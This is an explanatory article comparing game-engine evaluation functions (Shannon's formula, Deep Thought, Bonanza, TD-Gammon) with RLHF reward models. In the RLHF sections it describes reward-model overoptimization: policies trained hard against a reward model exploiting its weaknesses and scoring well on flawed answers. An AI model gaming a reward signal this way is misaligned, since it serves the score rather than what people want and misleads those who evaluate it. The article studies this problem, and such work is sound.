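# Human Judgment and Self-Play as Training Signals in Game Engines, and What They Show About Reward Models

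## How game engines judge a position, and how reward models resemble them

A game engine is a program that plays a board game such as chess, Go, backgammon or checkers. Most engines choose a move by looking ahead through possible continuations and scoring how good each resulting position is for one side. The rule or network that produces this score is called the evaluation function. Since 1950, programmers have built evaluation functions from the advice of strong players, records of human games, and games that engines play against themselves. Games allow an unusually clean test of these sources because the rules determine who won, regardless of anyone's opinion.

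Much of language model training relies on a reward model, a network that developers train to predict which of two outputs people prefer. The language model then learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. A game engine likewise chooses moves that lead to positions it evaluates highly, so errors in the scores carry over into what both systems choose.

### Why engines need an evaluation function

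In principle, a chess program could do without an evaluation function. It could follow every line of play to the end of the game, mark each ending as won, drawn or lost, and work backwards to the best first move. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, showed that this is impractical. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a 40-move game gives about 10¹²⁰ variations. A machine that checked one variation every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. Go has even more possible sequences. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced AlphaGo, gives figures of about 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game, or roughly 10³⁶⁰ sequences.

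Shannon proposed stopping the search after a few moves and estimating the value of the position. His illustrative formula counts a queen as 9, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1. It takes off half a point for each doubled, backward or isolated pawn, adds a tenth of a point for each legal move, and subtracts Black's total from White's. If White has a rook where Black has a bishop and a pawn, White is 1 point ahead on material. If Black also has ten more legal moves, the formula rates the position as equal. Shannon called the two fractional weights his own rough estimates, and he thought every chess principle probably had counterexamples.

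Search turns these estimates into a move. In Shannon's example, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. The program assumes that Black will pick the reply with the lowest evaluation, which leaves White with +1, −7 or −6, so White plays the move worth +1. A deeper search works the same way, taking the highest evaluation on White's turns and the lowest on Black's. Search therefore optimizes the evaluation function. It looks for the line of play that ends with the best evaluation among a very large number of positions, whether or not that evaluation is right.

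Shannon noticed that the formula can misjudge a position in the middle of an exchange. Suppose White captures a queen and the program stops searching there. The formula puts White nine points ahead, although Black will recapture on the next move. A program that always stopped at a fixed depth could choose moves that lead to such positions because they score well. Shannon proposed evaluating only "quiescent" positions, those with no exchange in progress. The formula was reasonable for the calm positions that chess maxims describe, but a search through every legal move also reaches positions in the middle of an exchange.

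### Policy and value

Silver and colleagues distinguish two ways of shrinking the search tree. An evaluation reduces its depth, because the engine can stop partway through a line of play and use a number in place of the moves that would have followed. A policy reduces its breadth by giving each legal move a probability of being played, so that the engine spends its time on the likely moves.

AlphaGo evaluates a position with a value network, which predicts the result of the game. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, a value of 0.5 corresponds to winning three games in four. The value depends on who is playing. The same position may be nearly won between masters but close to even between beginners who cannot turn the advantage into a win. Nobody can compute the value under perfect play for chess or Go, so engines estimate the value under some actual policy. One way is to average the results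 of many playouts, which are fast simulated games from the position to the end.

Policy and value can come from different sources and differ in quality. A network may predict a strong player's next move very well and still be poor at estimating who is winning.

### Where the numbers come from

Experts can set the weights by hand, as Shannon did with the piece values that every chess beginner learns.

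Programmers can also fit the weights to human choices. When a strong player picks a move, comparison training adjusts a scoring function until that move scores above the rejected ones. Gerald Tesauro applied this method to backgammon in the late 1980s. Coulom's 2007 paper *Computing Elo Ratings of Move Patterns in the Game of Go* treated each move played in 652 Go games as a win over every other legal move, and computed a strength for each pattern of stones. A program that always played the top-rated move was "a terribly weak Go player", prone to huge blunders. The same patterns made a program with search much stronger, so they worked as a policy but not as an evaluation.

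An engine can instead learn from the results of its own games. Shannon imagined a higher-level program that would change the weights according to which versions won, though he considered the methods of the time impractical. AlphaGo's value network, which learned to predict the winners of self-play games, is a later form of the idea.

Human-derived signals are rules, judgments, comparisons and recorded moves that come from people. Self-generated signals come from an engine's own games and searches. They have their own sources of error, because the games contain the engine's mistakes and leave out positions it never reaches, but the result of every game is a correct label.

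### Bradley–Terry and Elo

A comparison records only which of two options won. The usual way to turn many comparisons into a scale is the Bradley–Terry model. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, with parameters that he called "playing strengths", and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, according to Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*. Each option gets a score r, and the model sets

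P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If a leads by 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the probability is 1 / 1.37, or about 73%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed results most probable.

Chess ratings use the same curve. The Elo formula for the expected result between two players is

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_a − R_b)/400))

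The Elo and Bradley–Terry formulas differ only in their base and unit. One unit of Bradley–Terry score equals 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10, or about 174 Elo points.

| Score difference | Probability that the higher-scored option wins | Elo difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 87 |
| 1 | 73% | 174 |
| 2 | 88% | 347 |
| 3 | 95% | 521 |

Reward models can be fitted with the same statistical model that underlies chess ratings. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games, then used this model to fit a reward to their choices. They compared the resulting scale to chess ratings. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, converts reward-model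 scores into Elo points for chatbots by multiplying by 174. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) builds on the same family of models.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. It also places all the options on a single line, which, as Coulom points out, cannot represent a cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. A score difference measures how reliably one option beats another, not how much better it is. Fixing a clumsy sentence that nearly every reader notices therefore raises an answer's score a lot, while correcting a factual error that most readers miss barely changes it. This does no harm in chess, where the aim is to win more often, but it can when people are judging answers. The Anthropic researchers did not expect their crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and found that the workers often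 preferred answers containing web links that did not work.

### RLHF in three steps

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to score highly on a reward model. The standard method comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT.

1. Contractors write examples of good answers, and the developers train a language model to imitate them. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts for this.
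2. The model produces several answers to each of a further set of prompts, about 33,000 in this case, and contractors rank four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The developers fit a reward model to the pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula, using as the loss the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the human choice. If the preferred answer leads by 1, the loss is 0.31; if it trails by 1, the loss is 1.31.
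3. The language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

During the last step the developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The quantity to maximize is

reward − β × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues added it to reduce overoptimization, which means pushing a stand-in measure so far that it keeps rising while the thing it stood for falls. (Later experiments measured how this happens.)

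*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on the method, shows that the best possible policy under this objective multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and their scores differ by 1. At β = 1, the trained model gives the better-scored answer 73% of the time, which is also the share of judges who would prefer it. At β = 0.1, the odds in its favor become about 22,000 to 1, even though more than a quarter of judgments would still go against it.

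According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still used such a penalty as of 2026. Developers often leave it out when a mechanical check, such as comparing the output with a known answer to a mathematics problem, replaces the reward model. Lambert says in *Lecture 10* of the accompanying course that they do this because checked rewards are much less prone to overoptimization.

### Matching the parts

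| Game engine | Language model trained with RLHF |
|---|---|
| Evaluation function | Reward model |
| Search, or training against the evaluation | Reinforcement learning, or choosing the best-scored of several answers |
| Outcome under the rules | What people want from the answer |

Choosing among several answers is the closest counterpart to a game engine's search. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* describes a system, used for part of the data collection, that usually generated 16 candidate answers and selected among them with a reward model. This is like an engine looking one move ahead and scoring each resulting position with a learned evaluation.

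The reward model corresponds less exactly to a value network. A value network predicts a later outcome, and the end of the game shows whether the prediction was right. A reward model scores a finished answer, and training treats that score as final. Lambert describes the reward model as replacing the part of the environment that provides rewards. The bottom row of the table is the loosest match. Chess has one definition of a win, but people want several things from an answer, including accuracy, tact, and the right tone and length. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* observes that a reward model compresses all of these into a single number, along with the annotators' culture and the way the interface framed the comparison.

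### Limiting and misleading

A human-derived signal can fail an optimizer in two ways, and each case that follows turns on which of them occurred.

The training signal may limit the optimizer. More search or training then helps less and less, and the system stops improving somewhere near the level of the people who supplied the judgments. It can exceed that level, because fitting one function to thousands of judgments averages out individual mistakes, and search adds lookahead that the judges may have lacked. But the signal cannot supply a distinction that none of the judges made. Human judgments are also noisy. The contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and Ouyang and colleagues found that reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside the training group about 70% of the time.

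The signal may also mislead the optimizer, so that the system gets worse as it optimizes harder. Shannon's half-finished queen exchange is a small example, because a wider search through unsettled positions has more chances to find a false nine-point lead. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* reports that in Anthropic's experiments, reward-model scores matched human preferences closely within the range of the training data, but significant failures appeared when training pushed towards much higher scores. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting fresh comparisons while the system learned kept it from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

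To tell a limit from a misleading signal, a researcher can hold the signal fixed, increase the search or training, and measure the real outcome. If the outcome levels off, that indicates a limit, and if it gets worse, that indicates a misleading signal. The same signal can produce both, with the outcome improving under light optimization, then leveling off, then declining. The optimized score can't distinguish these cases because it rises in all of them. An engine's developers can measure the real outcome by playing a match and counting the wins, but developers of a language model usually have to rely on human judges again, who may overlook the same errors as the people who made the original comparisons.

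## Deep Blue and chess evaluation built from expert knowledge

For decades the strongest chess programs followed Shannon's plan of combining search with a weighted sum of the features that strong players care about. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was the most famous engine of this kind. Top engines kept using this approach until Stockfish, a free engine, replaced its hand-written rules with a learned evaluation.

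### One position worked through Shannon's formula

Suppose White has a king on g5, a bishop on d3 and a pawn on h5, and Black has only a king, in the corner on h8. Shannon's formula scores the position like this:

| Term | White | Black | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bishops, 3 each | 1 | 0 | +3.0 |
| Pawns, 1 each | 1 | 0 | +1.0 |
| Isolated pawns, −0.5 each | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Legal moves, 0.1 each | 19 | 2 | +1.7 |
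| Total | | | +5.2 |

This position is a draw, even though a score of +5.2 is slightly more than the value of a rook and a player that far ahead nearly always wins. White's pawn has to promote on h8, a dark square, and White's bishop moves only on light squares, so White can never drive the black king away from the corner.

Each of the weights is reasonable, since an extra bishop and pawn usually win. Shannon intended the formula for the middle of the game and expected a different program to handle endings. But an engine that looks ahead from the middle of the game has to score endings too. If White can choose between a won ending that the formula scores at +3 and a series of exchanges leading to the drawn position, the engine will choose the exchanges. A deeper search can make this worse, because it finds such exchanges from further away. It also doesn't soon reveal the draw, because the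 score stays high until the search reaches fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, when the rules end the game.

A programmer who knows this ending can write a special rule for it, but not for exceptions that nobody has thought of. Shannon's appendix lists further terms, such as passed pawns, rooks on open files, pins and attacks on the squares around the king, and he wanted to set their weights by experiment. *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility* (1950) says that skilled players use subtle and complex concepts, which a programmer has to reduce to their simplest form. These simple forms can also interfere with each other. In *How Do You Automatically Tune Your Evaluation Tables*, Likens quotes a chess programmer's example of an engine that overrates moving the a-pawn from a2 to a4 because the mobility term rewards the two squares gained by the rook behind it.

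### Fitting Deep Thought's weights to grandmaster games

Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, came from a group at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. Its evaluation function had roughly 100 features, and Murray Campbell, a member of the team, first guessed their weights. The team then adjusted the weights using 868 grandmaster games, assuming that the winner's moves were better than the alternatives. Thomas Nitsche had described this idea for chess in 1982, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Automated Tuning*.

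1. The team discarded the loser's moves and the first few moves of each game. For each remaining position, Deep Thought ran a shallow search on every legal move, continued until any captures were over, and recorded the features of the position at the end of the best line.
2. If the grandmaster's move did not score highest, the tuning program raised the target score for that move and lowered the targets for the others by the same total. With 20 legal moves, raising one target by 0.19 of a pawn meant lowering each of the other 19 by 0.01. Without this balance, the scores inflated.
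3. A least-squares fit found the weights that minimized the sum of the squared differences between scores and targets. The team then repeated the process with the new weights.

The tuning program ignored moves that changed the score by more than half a pawn, because a swing that large usually came from a tactic the features could not describe.

The fit found some real chess knowledge. It gave a larger bonus for advancing pawns near the center of the board, and Campbell recognized in the new tables several principles that nobody had programmed. But matching more grandmaster moves did not reliably improve the program's play. *Evaluation Function Tuning via Ordinal Correlation* (Gomboc, Marsland and Buro, 2004) reports the team's conclusion that maximizing agreement with grandmasters was "not really the same thing" as playing more strongly. The best weights usually appeared after 10 to 15 rounds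 of fitting, although agreement kept rising until round 20 or 30. At one stage the fit matched more moves but pushed the scores of good and bad moves closer together, which made the program's play more erratic, and the team had to add a correction to keep the scores apart.

### Deep Blue's hand-set evaluation

Deep Blue's evaluation was much larger, with about 8,000 patterns built into its chips. Its developers created and tuned most of the features and weights by hand, according to *Large-Scale Optimization for Evaluation Functions with Minimax Search* (Hoki and Kaneko, 2014). The developers set out to include every evaluation term in the chess books and added terms for every known weakness of computer players. They also left room to attach extra hardware in case new weaknesses turned up. Grandmaster Joel Benjamin helped them look for these by playing against the machine.

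Comparison training, which Tesauro introduced in *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training*, played a small part in tuning Deep Blue, where a version of it adjusted some of the weights. Hoki and Kaneko point out that Tesauro did not explain the procedure or say whether it was automatic.

In his 2001 work on chess, Tesauro fitted fewer than 200 evaluation weights. His method compares the expert's move with each alternative by scoring the position at the end of the best line that follows each move. The penalty is close to 0 if the expert's line scores much higher and close to 1 if it scores much lower. Playing out the captures before comparing positions gave better weights, and weights fitted with shallow searches also worked in games with deeper searches.

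### When agreement rises and play gets worse

Gomboc and colleagues measured the gap that the Deep Thought team had noticed. They used *Chess Informant*, a series of books in which experts give positions one of seven verdicts, from "White is winning" to "Black is winning". The researchers then tuned eleven weights in Crafty, a strong free engine, so that it would rank 32,768 of these positions in the same order as the experts. Their measure of agreement was Kendall's tau:

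tau = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in the opposite order) / all pairs

In the first experiment, all eleven weights started at 50, and Crafty scored 6% against the normal version. After 300 rounds of tuning it scored 57%, so the experts' verdicts had supplied enough information to roughly match what years of hand tuning had achieved. After 600 rounds the score fell to 49%.

The second experiment started from Crafty's normal weights. Tau rose from 0.42 to 0.51, but the tuned version's score in 60-game matches fell from 51% after 25 rounds to 34% after 125, then partly recovered to 43% after 150. The weight on king safety had grown to almost four times its normal value. Together with a related weight, this made the evaluation count danger to Crafty's own king heavily and danger to the opponent's king hardly at all. When the researchers held those two weights fixed and tuned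 the other nine, they found no significant difference in strength between the tuned version and normal Crafty.

Sixty games is a small sample, but a score of 34% is implausibly low for an equally strong program. Gomboc and colleagues suggest that the fit may have learned quirks of the training positions, or that human assessments may not be the best target for a computer. The second explanation seems more likely, because eleven weights are too few to memorize much of 32,768 positions. An expert's assessment can depend on things that Crafty's features leave out, and a fit can account for those only by distorting the weights of the features Crafty does have.

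Hand tuning avoids this trap because programmers judge each change by playing games, but it is slow and relies heavily on guesswork. David, van den Herik and colleagues observe in *Simulating Human Grandmasters* (2017, first presented in 2009) that raising three weights may weaken a program unless the programmer also raises a fourth. A programmer who tests one change at a time will miss such combinations.

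### Bonanza and forty million weights

The fitted approach had its greatest success in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board. Kunihito Hoki's program Bonanza had more than forty million weights, too many for any team to set by hand. Most of them applied to a specific placement of a king and two other pieces, such as a king on b2 with gold generals on c2 and b4.

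Hoki and Kaneko fitted the weights to 47,566 game records, mostly of professional games, and kept another 1,000 for testing. The training games supplied about 4.5 million expert moves and 368 million comparisons between an expert's move and an alternative. If x is the lead of the expert's move over an alternative after a shallow search, the cost of that comparison is

cost = 1 / (1 + exp(0.0273x))

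On this scale a pawn is worth about 120. The loss is 0.06 when the expert's move scores 100 higher than the alternative, 0.5 when the two are equal, and 0.94 when the expert's move scores 100 lower. This is the Bradley–Terry probability that the alternative would win the comparison, with the scores in different units. In Bonanza's fit, the loss on a single comparison can't exceed 1, which keeps a few strange moves from dominating the result, whereas the logarithmic loss used to train InstructGPT's reward model has no upper limit.

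Hoki and Kaneko constrained the weights by fixing the sum of the piece values and penalizing every other nonzero weight. Without the penalty, the program's agreement with the training games kept rising, but its agreement with the test games began to fall after about 50 rounds. With the penalty, 96% of the weights stayed at zero, and the program chose the expert's move in 37% of the test positions.

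In Bonanza, unlike Deep Thought and Crafty, playing strength rose along with agreement with expert moves. In one experiment, a version with fewer features raised its win rate against a mostly hand-tuned program from 11% to 59%. Tesauro's method, given the same features and starting weights, never got past 20%. Bonanza won the World Computer Shogi Championship in 2006 and 2013, and no program with a conventional hand-written evaluation reached the top five from 2009 to 2013.

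Richer features, far more games and a check against unseen positions probably all contributed to the difference. The success doesn't make agreement with experts a safe target in general. *Optimizing Objective Function Parameters for Strength in Computer Game-Playing* notes that increasing this agreement does not always make a program stronger.

Hoki and Kaneko also tested how much the quality of the judges matters. They refitted the weights to equally large sets of amateur games and played the resulting programs against the version fitted to expert games. The program fitted to games by the weakest amateurs, rated 1010 to 1279 on a Japanese shogi site, won 33% of its games, and the one fitted to games by amateurs rated above 2050 won 42%. The stronger amateurs' games produced the better program, but the win rates imply a gap of only about 70 Elo, while the players' ratings differed by at least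 770 points. Although the two rating scales differ, the contrast is large enough to suggest that fitting and search together made up for many of the weaker players' mistakes.

### Game results as the signal

*Simulating Human Grandmasters* shows what game results can add to imitation. Its chess program had 35 parameters, which started at random values. A genetic algorithm kept a population of 100 sets of values, combined the more successful sets, and made small random changes. It judged each set by how often it chose the winner's move in 5,000 positions from games between grandmasters rated above 2600. After 200 generations, the best set matched 32.4% of these moves and 30.7% of the moves in 5,000 new positions. With that set, the program scored 50.9% in 500 games against the chess program Crafty.

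David and colleagues repeated this ten times and had the ten winners play one another for 50 generations, now selecting the parameters by game results. The best program scored 60.9% against Crafty and was about 60 Elo stronger than the best imitator. It had the same 35 parameters, so better features can't explain the gain. More imitation probably wouldn't have produced it, since the average number of matched moves had already leveled off.

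Learning from human games still saved a lot of computing time. David and colleagues calculated that if 100 programs each played all the others at ten seconds a game, a single generation would take 825 minutes. Earlier attempts to evolve chess programs from random weights by playing games had produced weak players. Imitating human games produced ten competent programs in about 20 hours, and game results could then show which of them were stronger.

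*DeepChess* (David, Netanyahu and Wolf, 2016) trained a neural network to compare two positions and predict which is better for White, without any human judging the comparisons. Each training pair had one position from a game White won and one from a game White lost, and the network learned to pick the one from the win. The games came from a public collection of 640,000 games between computer programs. The researchers took ten positions from each decisive game, leaving out the first five moves and any position where the next move was a capture.

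DeepChess learns from pairs, as a reward model does, but its labels come from game results rather than experts' opinions about which positions are good. Some labels are wrong, because a player who was losing in the sampled position may have won through the play that followed.

The network picked the correct position in 98% of held-out pairs. This figure may be too high, since the researchers describe setting aside positions rather than whole games, so the network could have trained on other positions from the same games. The match results are better evidence. DeepChess replaced the evaluation function in Falcon, an engine with more than 100 parameters that its developers had tuned by hand for nearly ten years. The new version scored 51.5 to 48.5 against the original even though its evaluation ran four times slower. With four times as much thinking time to offset this, it won 63.5 to 36.5.

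### What the 1997 match shows

The obvious objection to worrying about these errors is that Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3.5 to 2.5 with an evaluation that came mostly from human experts and had gaps its builders knew they might have to fill. Its search also optimized very hard for a high score on that evaluation. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) describes a machine whose 480 custom chips together examined around 200 million positions per second. One of Hsu's original goals for Deep Thought had been to see what would happen if an earlier type of chess machine ran a thousand times faster. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) credit the victory to several factors, including this parallel search, the complex evaluation and a database of grandmaster games.

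The match shows that heavy optimization of an imperfect evaluation can work very well, at least in chess. One reason is that search, besides looking for high scores, plays out captures and finds checkmates, so the engine doesn't have to guess their consequences. Gomboc and colleagues found that agreement between Crafty's scores and the experts' verdicts rose from a tau of 0.21 when it searched one move deep to 0.58 at seven moves deep, with no change to the evaluation. Optimizing a language model against a reward model has no such correction built in, because producing a higher-scoring answer does not by itself test whether the answer is true.

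Search corrects an evaluation error only if its consequences appear within the search depth. A misjudged exchange shows up within a few moves, but the bishop and pawn ending above can keep its false score for dozens. If such long-lasting errors had dominated in practice, deeper search would have made engines weaker. Hoki and Kaneko tested this by playing Bonanza against a copy that searched one move less deeply. The deeper version won 94% of its games at depth 2 and 78% at depth 8, so the advantage from extra search shrank with depth but was still large.

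However, the quality of the evaluation remained at least as important when the search was deeper. Hoki and Kaneko also matched the full version of Bonanza against one with a simpler evaluation, both searching to the same depth. The full version won 77% of its games at depth 2 and 84% at depth 8. Deep Blue's victory showed that its evaluation was good enough, with that much search, to beat the best human player, but not how much stronger the same machine would have been with a better evaluation.

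## Backgammon: one network trained on expert choices and on its own games

Deep Blue combined its evaluation with very deep search, but in backgammon search largely doesn't affect the comparison. Two players roll dice and move 15 checkers each in opposite directions along a track of 24 points, and the first to take them all off the board wins. Landing on an opponent's lone checker, called a blot, sends it back to the start, and two or more checkers on a point block the opponent. There are 21 different rolls with about 20 legal moves each, so every extra turn of lookahead multiplies the number of positions by about 400. Tesauro and Sejnowski explain in *A Parallel Network that Learns to Play Backgammon* (1989) that most programs and people therefore look only a turn or two ahead and rely on their evaluation of the position.

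Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, trained some networks on his own choices of move and others on the results of games they played against themselves. He gave both kinds the same description of the board. The self-play networks won more games.

### Comparison training

Tesauro and Sejnowski had first trained a network to score individual moves. Tesauro, acting as the expert, rated moves from −100 to +100 in about 3,200 positions. He rated only the few moves worth discussing in each position, so most legal moves had no rating, and the network sometimes trained on random scores for them. In one type of position, the network strengthened its own side of the board when it should have hit a blot (a lone, exposed checker). Adding one low rating for the wrong move had no effect, and the network corrected the mistake only after the researchers wrote about 20 examples.

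Comparison training replaced expert ratings of moves with records of the moves experts chose. Tesauro argued that experts do not think in absolute scores and that recording their choices is more natural. Each training example contains two positions reachable with the same roll, one of which the expert chose. The network learns to output 1 if the first position is better and 0 if the second is.

A network that only compares positions might rate a above b when a comes first and b above a when b comes first, or its ratings might form a cycle. Tesauro prevented both problems by building the network from two halves, one for each position. The halves have identical weights up to the output, so each reduces its position to a single score in the same way, and the output subtracts one score from the other. With the usual S-shaped output function, this difference sets the probability that a is better,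 as in the Bradley–Terry model. Swapping the positions turns an output of 0.8 into 0.2, and cycles are impossible because each position has a single score.

After training, either half of the network can be used alone as an evaluation function. A modern reward model has the same design, with answers in place of positions.

The training data came from 400 games in which Tesauro played both sides. To compare the new networks with ones trained on the same games by the older scoring method, he tested both against Gammontool, a commercial program from Sun Microsystems.

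| Measure | Scoring moves | Comparing positions |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with Tesauro, main class of positions | 58% | 65% |
| Wins against Gammontool | 59% | 64% |
| Wins against Tesauro | about 35% | about 42% |

The comparison network for the main class of positions had only 300 weights, while the older one had 8,000. The older networks made a terrible blunder about every other game, often for no reason that Tesauro could find. The new ones blundered less often, and usually for reasons he could identify. But they lost to their teacher more often than they won.

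Tesauro then built Neurogammon, which learned from expert data and took some hand-made features of the position as input. It won all five of its matches at the 1989 Computer Olympiad and became the first learning program to win a tournament, according to Tesauro's *Neurogammon Wins Computer Olympiad* (1989).

### How TD(λ) learns from a game's result

A game of backgammon between competent players lasts 50 to 60 moves and produces one result, so a learning method has to work out which positions deserve the credit. Tesauro used TD(λ), a form of temporal difference learning that Richard Sutton proposed in 1988. It works like this:

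1. The network estimates White's chance of winning after each legal move. White plays the move with the highest estimate, and Black plays the move with the lowest.
2. After each move, the training program compares the estimate for the previous position with the estimate for the new one. If White's chances have gone from 0.50 to 0.60, the earlier estimate was probably too low, and the program changes the weights to raise it.
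3. The program also corrects the estimates for positions further back in the game, by an amount that shrinks by a factor of λ with each step.
4. When the game ends, the actual result takes the place of the next estimate: 1 if White won and 0 if Black won.

If P_t is the estimate at step t, the update rule is

change in weights = α × (P_{t+1} − P_t) × Σ λ^(t−k) ∇P_k, summed over k = 1 to t

Here α sets the step size, and ∇P_k is the direction of change in the weights that raises the estimate for position k fastest. Tesauro used α = 0.1 and λ = 0.7.

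Suppose the network puts White's chances at 0.50, 0.60 and 0.55 in three successive positions, and White then wins. The differences are +0.10, −0.05 and +0.45. The total correction to the first estimate is proportional to

0.10 − 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.49 × 0.45 ≈ 0.29

With λ = 0 it would be 0.10, because each estimate would move only towards the next one. With λ = 1 the three differences would add up to 0.50, the gap between the first estimate and the result. Values of λ in between use both the final result and the network's later estimates, which are often better informed.

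There was little reason to expect this to work for a whole game of backgammon. Mathematicians had proved convergence only for much simpler evaluation functions with players whose strategies stay fixed. A network that chooses its own moves could settle on a bad strategy that looked sound because it never played against a different one. It would also start with random weights, and games between random players can last thousands of moves. Tesauro ran the full-game experiment mainly as a baseline for more sensible approaches.

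### The 1991 experiment

*Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* (Tesauro, 1992) describes two sets of networks with the same 198 inputs. The inputs recorded how many checkers each side had on each point, how many were off the board or waiting to re-enter, and whose turn it was, but included no backgammon concepts. One set learned by comparison training from more than 15,000 positions labeled with the moves Tesauro chose, and the other learned by TD(λ) from self-play. Networks in both sets had from 0 to 40 hidden units, the internal nodes that let a network combine its inputs in complex ways.

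With random weights, a network won about 1% of its games against Gammontool. After training, the best self-play network won 66.2% and the best expert-trained one 59.4%, each over 10,000 games. Against each other, the self-play network won 55% of 10,000 games, a margin far too large to be luck. Tesauro estimated that a decent intermediate player would win about 60% of games against Gammontool and an expert about 75%, so the gap between the two networks was nearly half the gap between those players. Boyan (1992) confirmed the self-play result with his own implementation.

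The expert-trained networks did better only at matching Tesauro's choices on 500 test positions. Deep Thought's developers saw the same mismatch between agreement with experts and playing strength in chess, as did Gomboc and colleagues. In backgammon, this may be partly because Tesauro supplied both the training choices and the test answers. As he points out, a network can learn an expert's consistent errors and arbitrary habits of style, and a test based on that expert's moves will count them as correct.

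The self-play networks tended to run and attack, while the expert-trained ones built blockades, as Tesauro did. The blockading style often led to back games, in which a player who is far behind holds points deep in the opponent's territory and waits for a late chance to hit. These positions are hard to evaluate, and the networks played them badly. Tesauro suggests that imitation can lead a learner into situations it cannot handle, whereas a self-play learner at least practices the situations its own strategy produces.

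This is plausible, but Tesauro inferred it from watching the games and did not test it separately. One test would be to have the expert choose moves in positions the network had reached. Tesauro and Sejnowski had done some of this for their earlier network, adding about 800 positions it had misplayed against Tesauro or itself.

### What else could explain the gap

The two kinds of training differed in the amount of data as well as its source. The largest self-play network trained on 200,000 games, or more than ten million positions, while the expert-trained networks trained on about 15,000 positions. Counting positions exaggerates the difference. Choosing one of 20 moves conveys at most about 4.3 bits, so 15,000 choices contain up to 65,000 bits. By Tesauro's count, a game's result conveys one bit, or two if it also records whether the winner scored a gammon (a win worth double), so 200,000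 games contain 200,000 to 400,000 bits. On this rough measure, the self-play network had three to six times as much information.

In a simplified endgame that Tesauro studied separately, networks trained on a fixed set of expert choices stopped improving once he had added enough hidden units, because they began to fit the peculiarities of their examples. Networks trained through self-play kept improving as he added units. So we can't tell from the full-game experiment whether Tesauro's choices were a poor signal or there were just too few of them. For a developer the two problems are related, because a computer can generate another 100,000 games in about a week, but a person cannot label another million positions.

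The choices also came from one person, so no other experts' choices could average out his mistakes. Tesauro and Sejnowski describe Tesauro as a strong player, but he was not a world champion. His networks might have done better with a stronger teacher, although the shogi program Bonanza lost surprisingly little strength when it learned from amateurs.

Expert training could achieve more than 59.4%. The 1988 networks had reached 64% with a different description of the board and separate networks for different phases of the game. Neurogammon reached 65%, and over 10,000 games it finished level with the best self-play network. The experiment showed that self-play gave a better result than expert training from the same raw inputs, and that it could match the best expert-trained program without any of that program's hand-made features.

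### Good predictions and good moves

Self-play training also has a mismatch, because TD(λ) trains a network to predict who will win, but the network is used to choose moves. Tesauro illustrates the difference with two moves whose true chances of winning are 0.846 and 0.840. A network that estimates them at 0.842 and 0.843 is very accurate but picks the wrong move, while one that estimates them at 0.719 and 0.621 picks the right move despite much larger errors.

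The self-play networks were closer to the second kind. Their estimates were typically off by about 10 percentage points, while the best move is often only about one point better than the alternatives. They still chose well because the positions they compare come from the same roll and are very similar, so a network tends to overestimate or underestimate them all by about the same amount. Comparison training avoids the problem by fitting the order of the moves directly.

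Tesauro could measure the mismatch exactly in the bearoff, the last phase of the game, when both sides are only taking checkers off the board, because tables give the true chances of winning there. As training went on, the networks' predictions kept getting more accurate, but their choice of moves usually peaked after several tens of thousands of games and then got worse. He suggests this may have happened because the training and test positions differed, or because lower prediction error was not the same as better play. The training used no human judgment, so a signal based on true results can also improve predictions while making move choices worse. Tesauro saw no such decline in the full game.

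Training on expert choices also compared well with self-play in the bearoff. Comparison-trained networks learned from only about 1,700 of Tesauro's choices, and self-play networks needed more hidden units to match them. Correct play is simple in these positions, and a strong player rarely makes mistakes.

### Human knowledge as an input

Tesauro then gave the self-play networks all of Neurogammon's hand-made features, such as the strength of a blockade and the probability that the opponent will hit a blot. In the conference version of *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, he reports that the best of these networks won 73% of its games against Gammontool and nearly 60% against Neurogammon.

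| Training signal | Raw board only | With hand-made features |
|---|---|---|
| Expert choices | 59.4% | 65% (Neurogammon) |
| Self-play | 66.2% | 73% |

Changing the training signal and adding the features each raised the score against Gammontool by roughly six to eight points. The bottom row doesn't isolate the effect of the features, because the network that scored 73% had twice as many hidden units as the one that scored 66.2% and trained on 300,000 games instead of 200,000. But the pattern suggests that expert knowledge was more useful for describing positions than for choosing the moves to imitate. A network trained to match an expert's moves is also trained to copy the expert's mistakes. A feature only gives the network another input, and training on game results can reduce that input's weight if it doesn't help.

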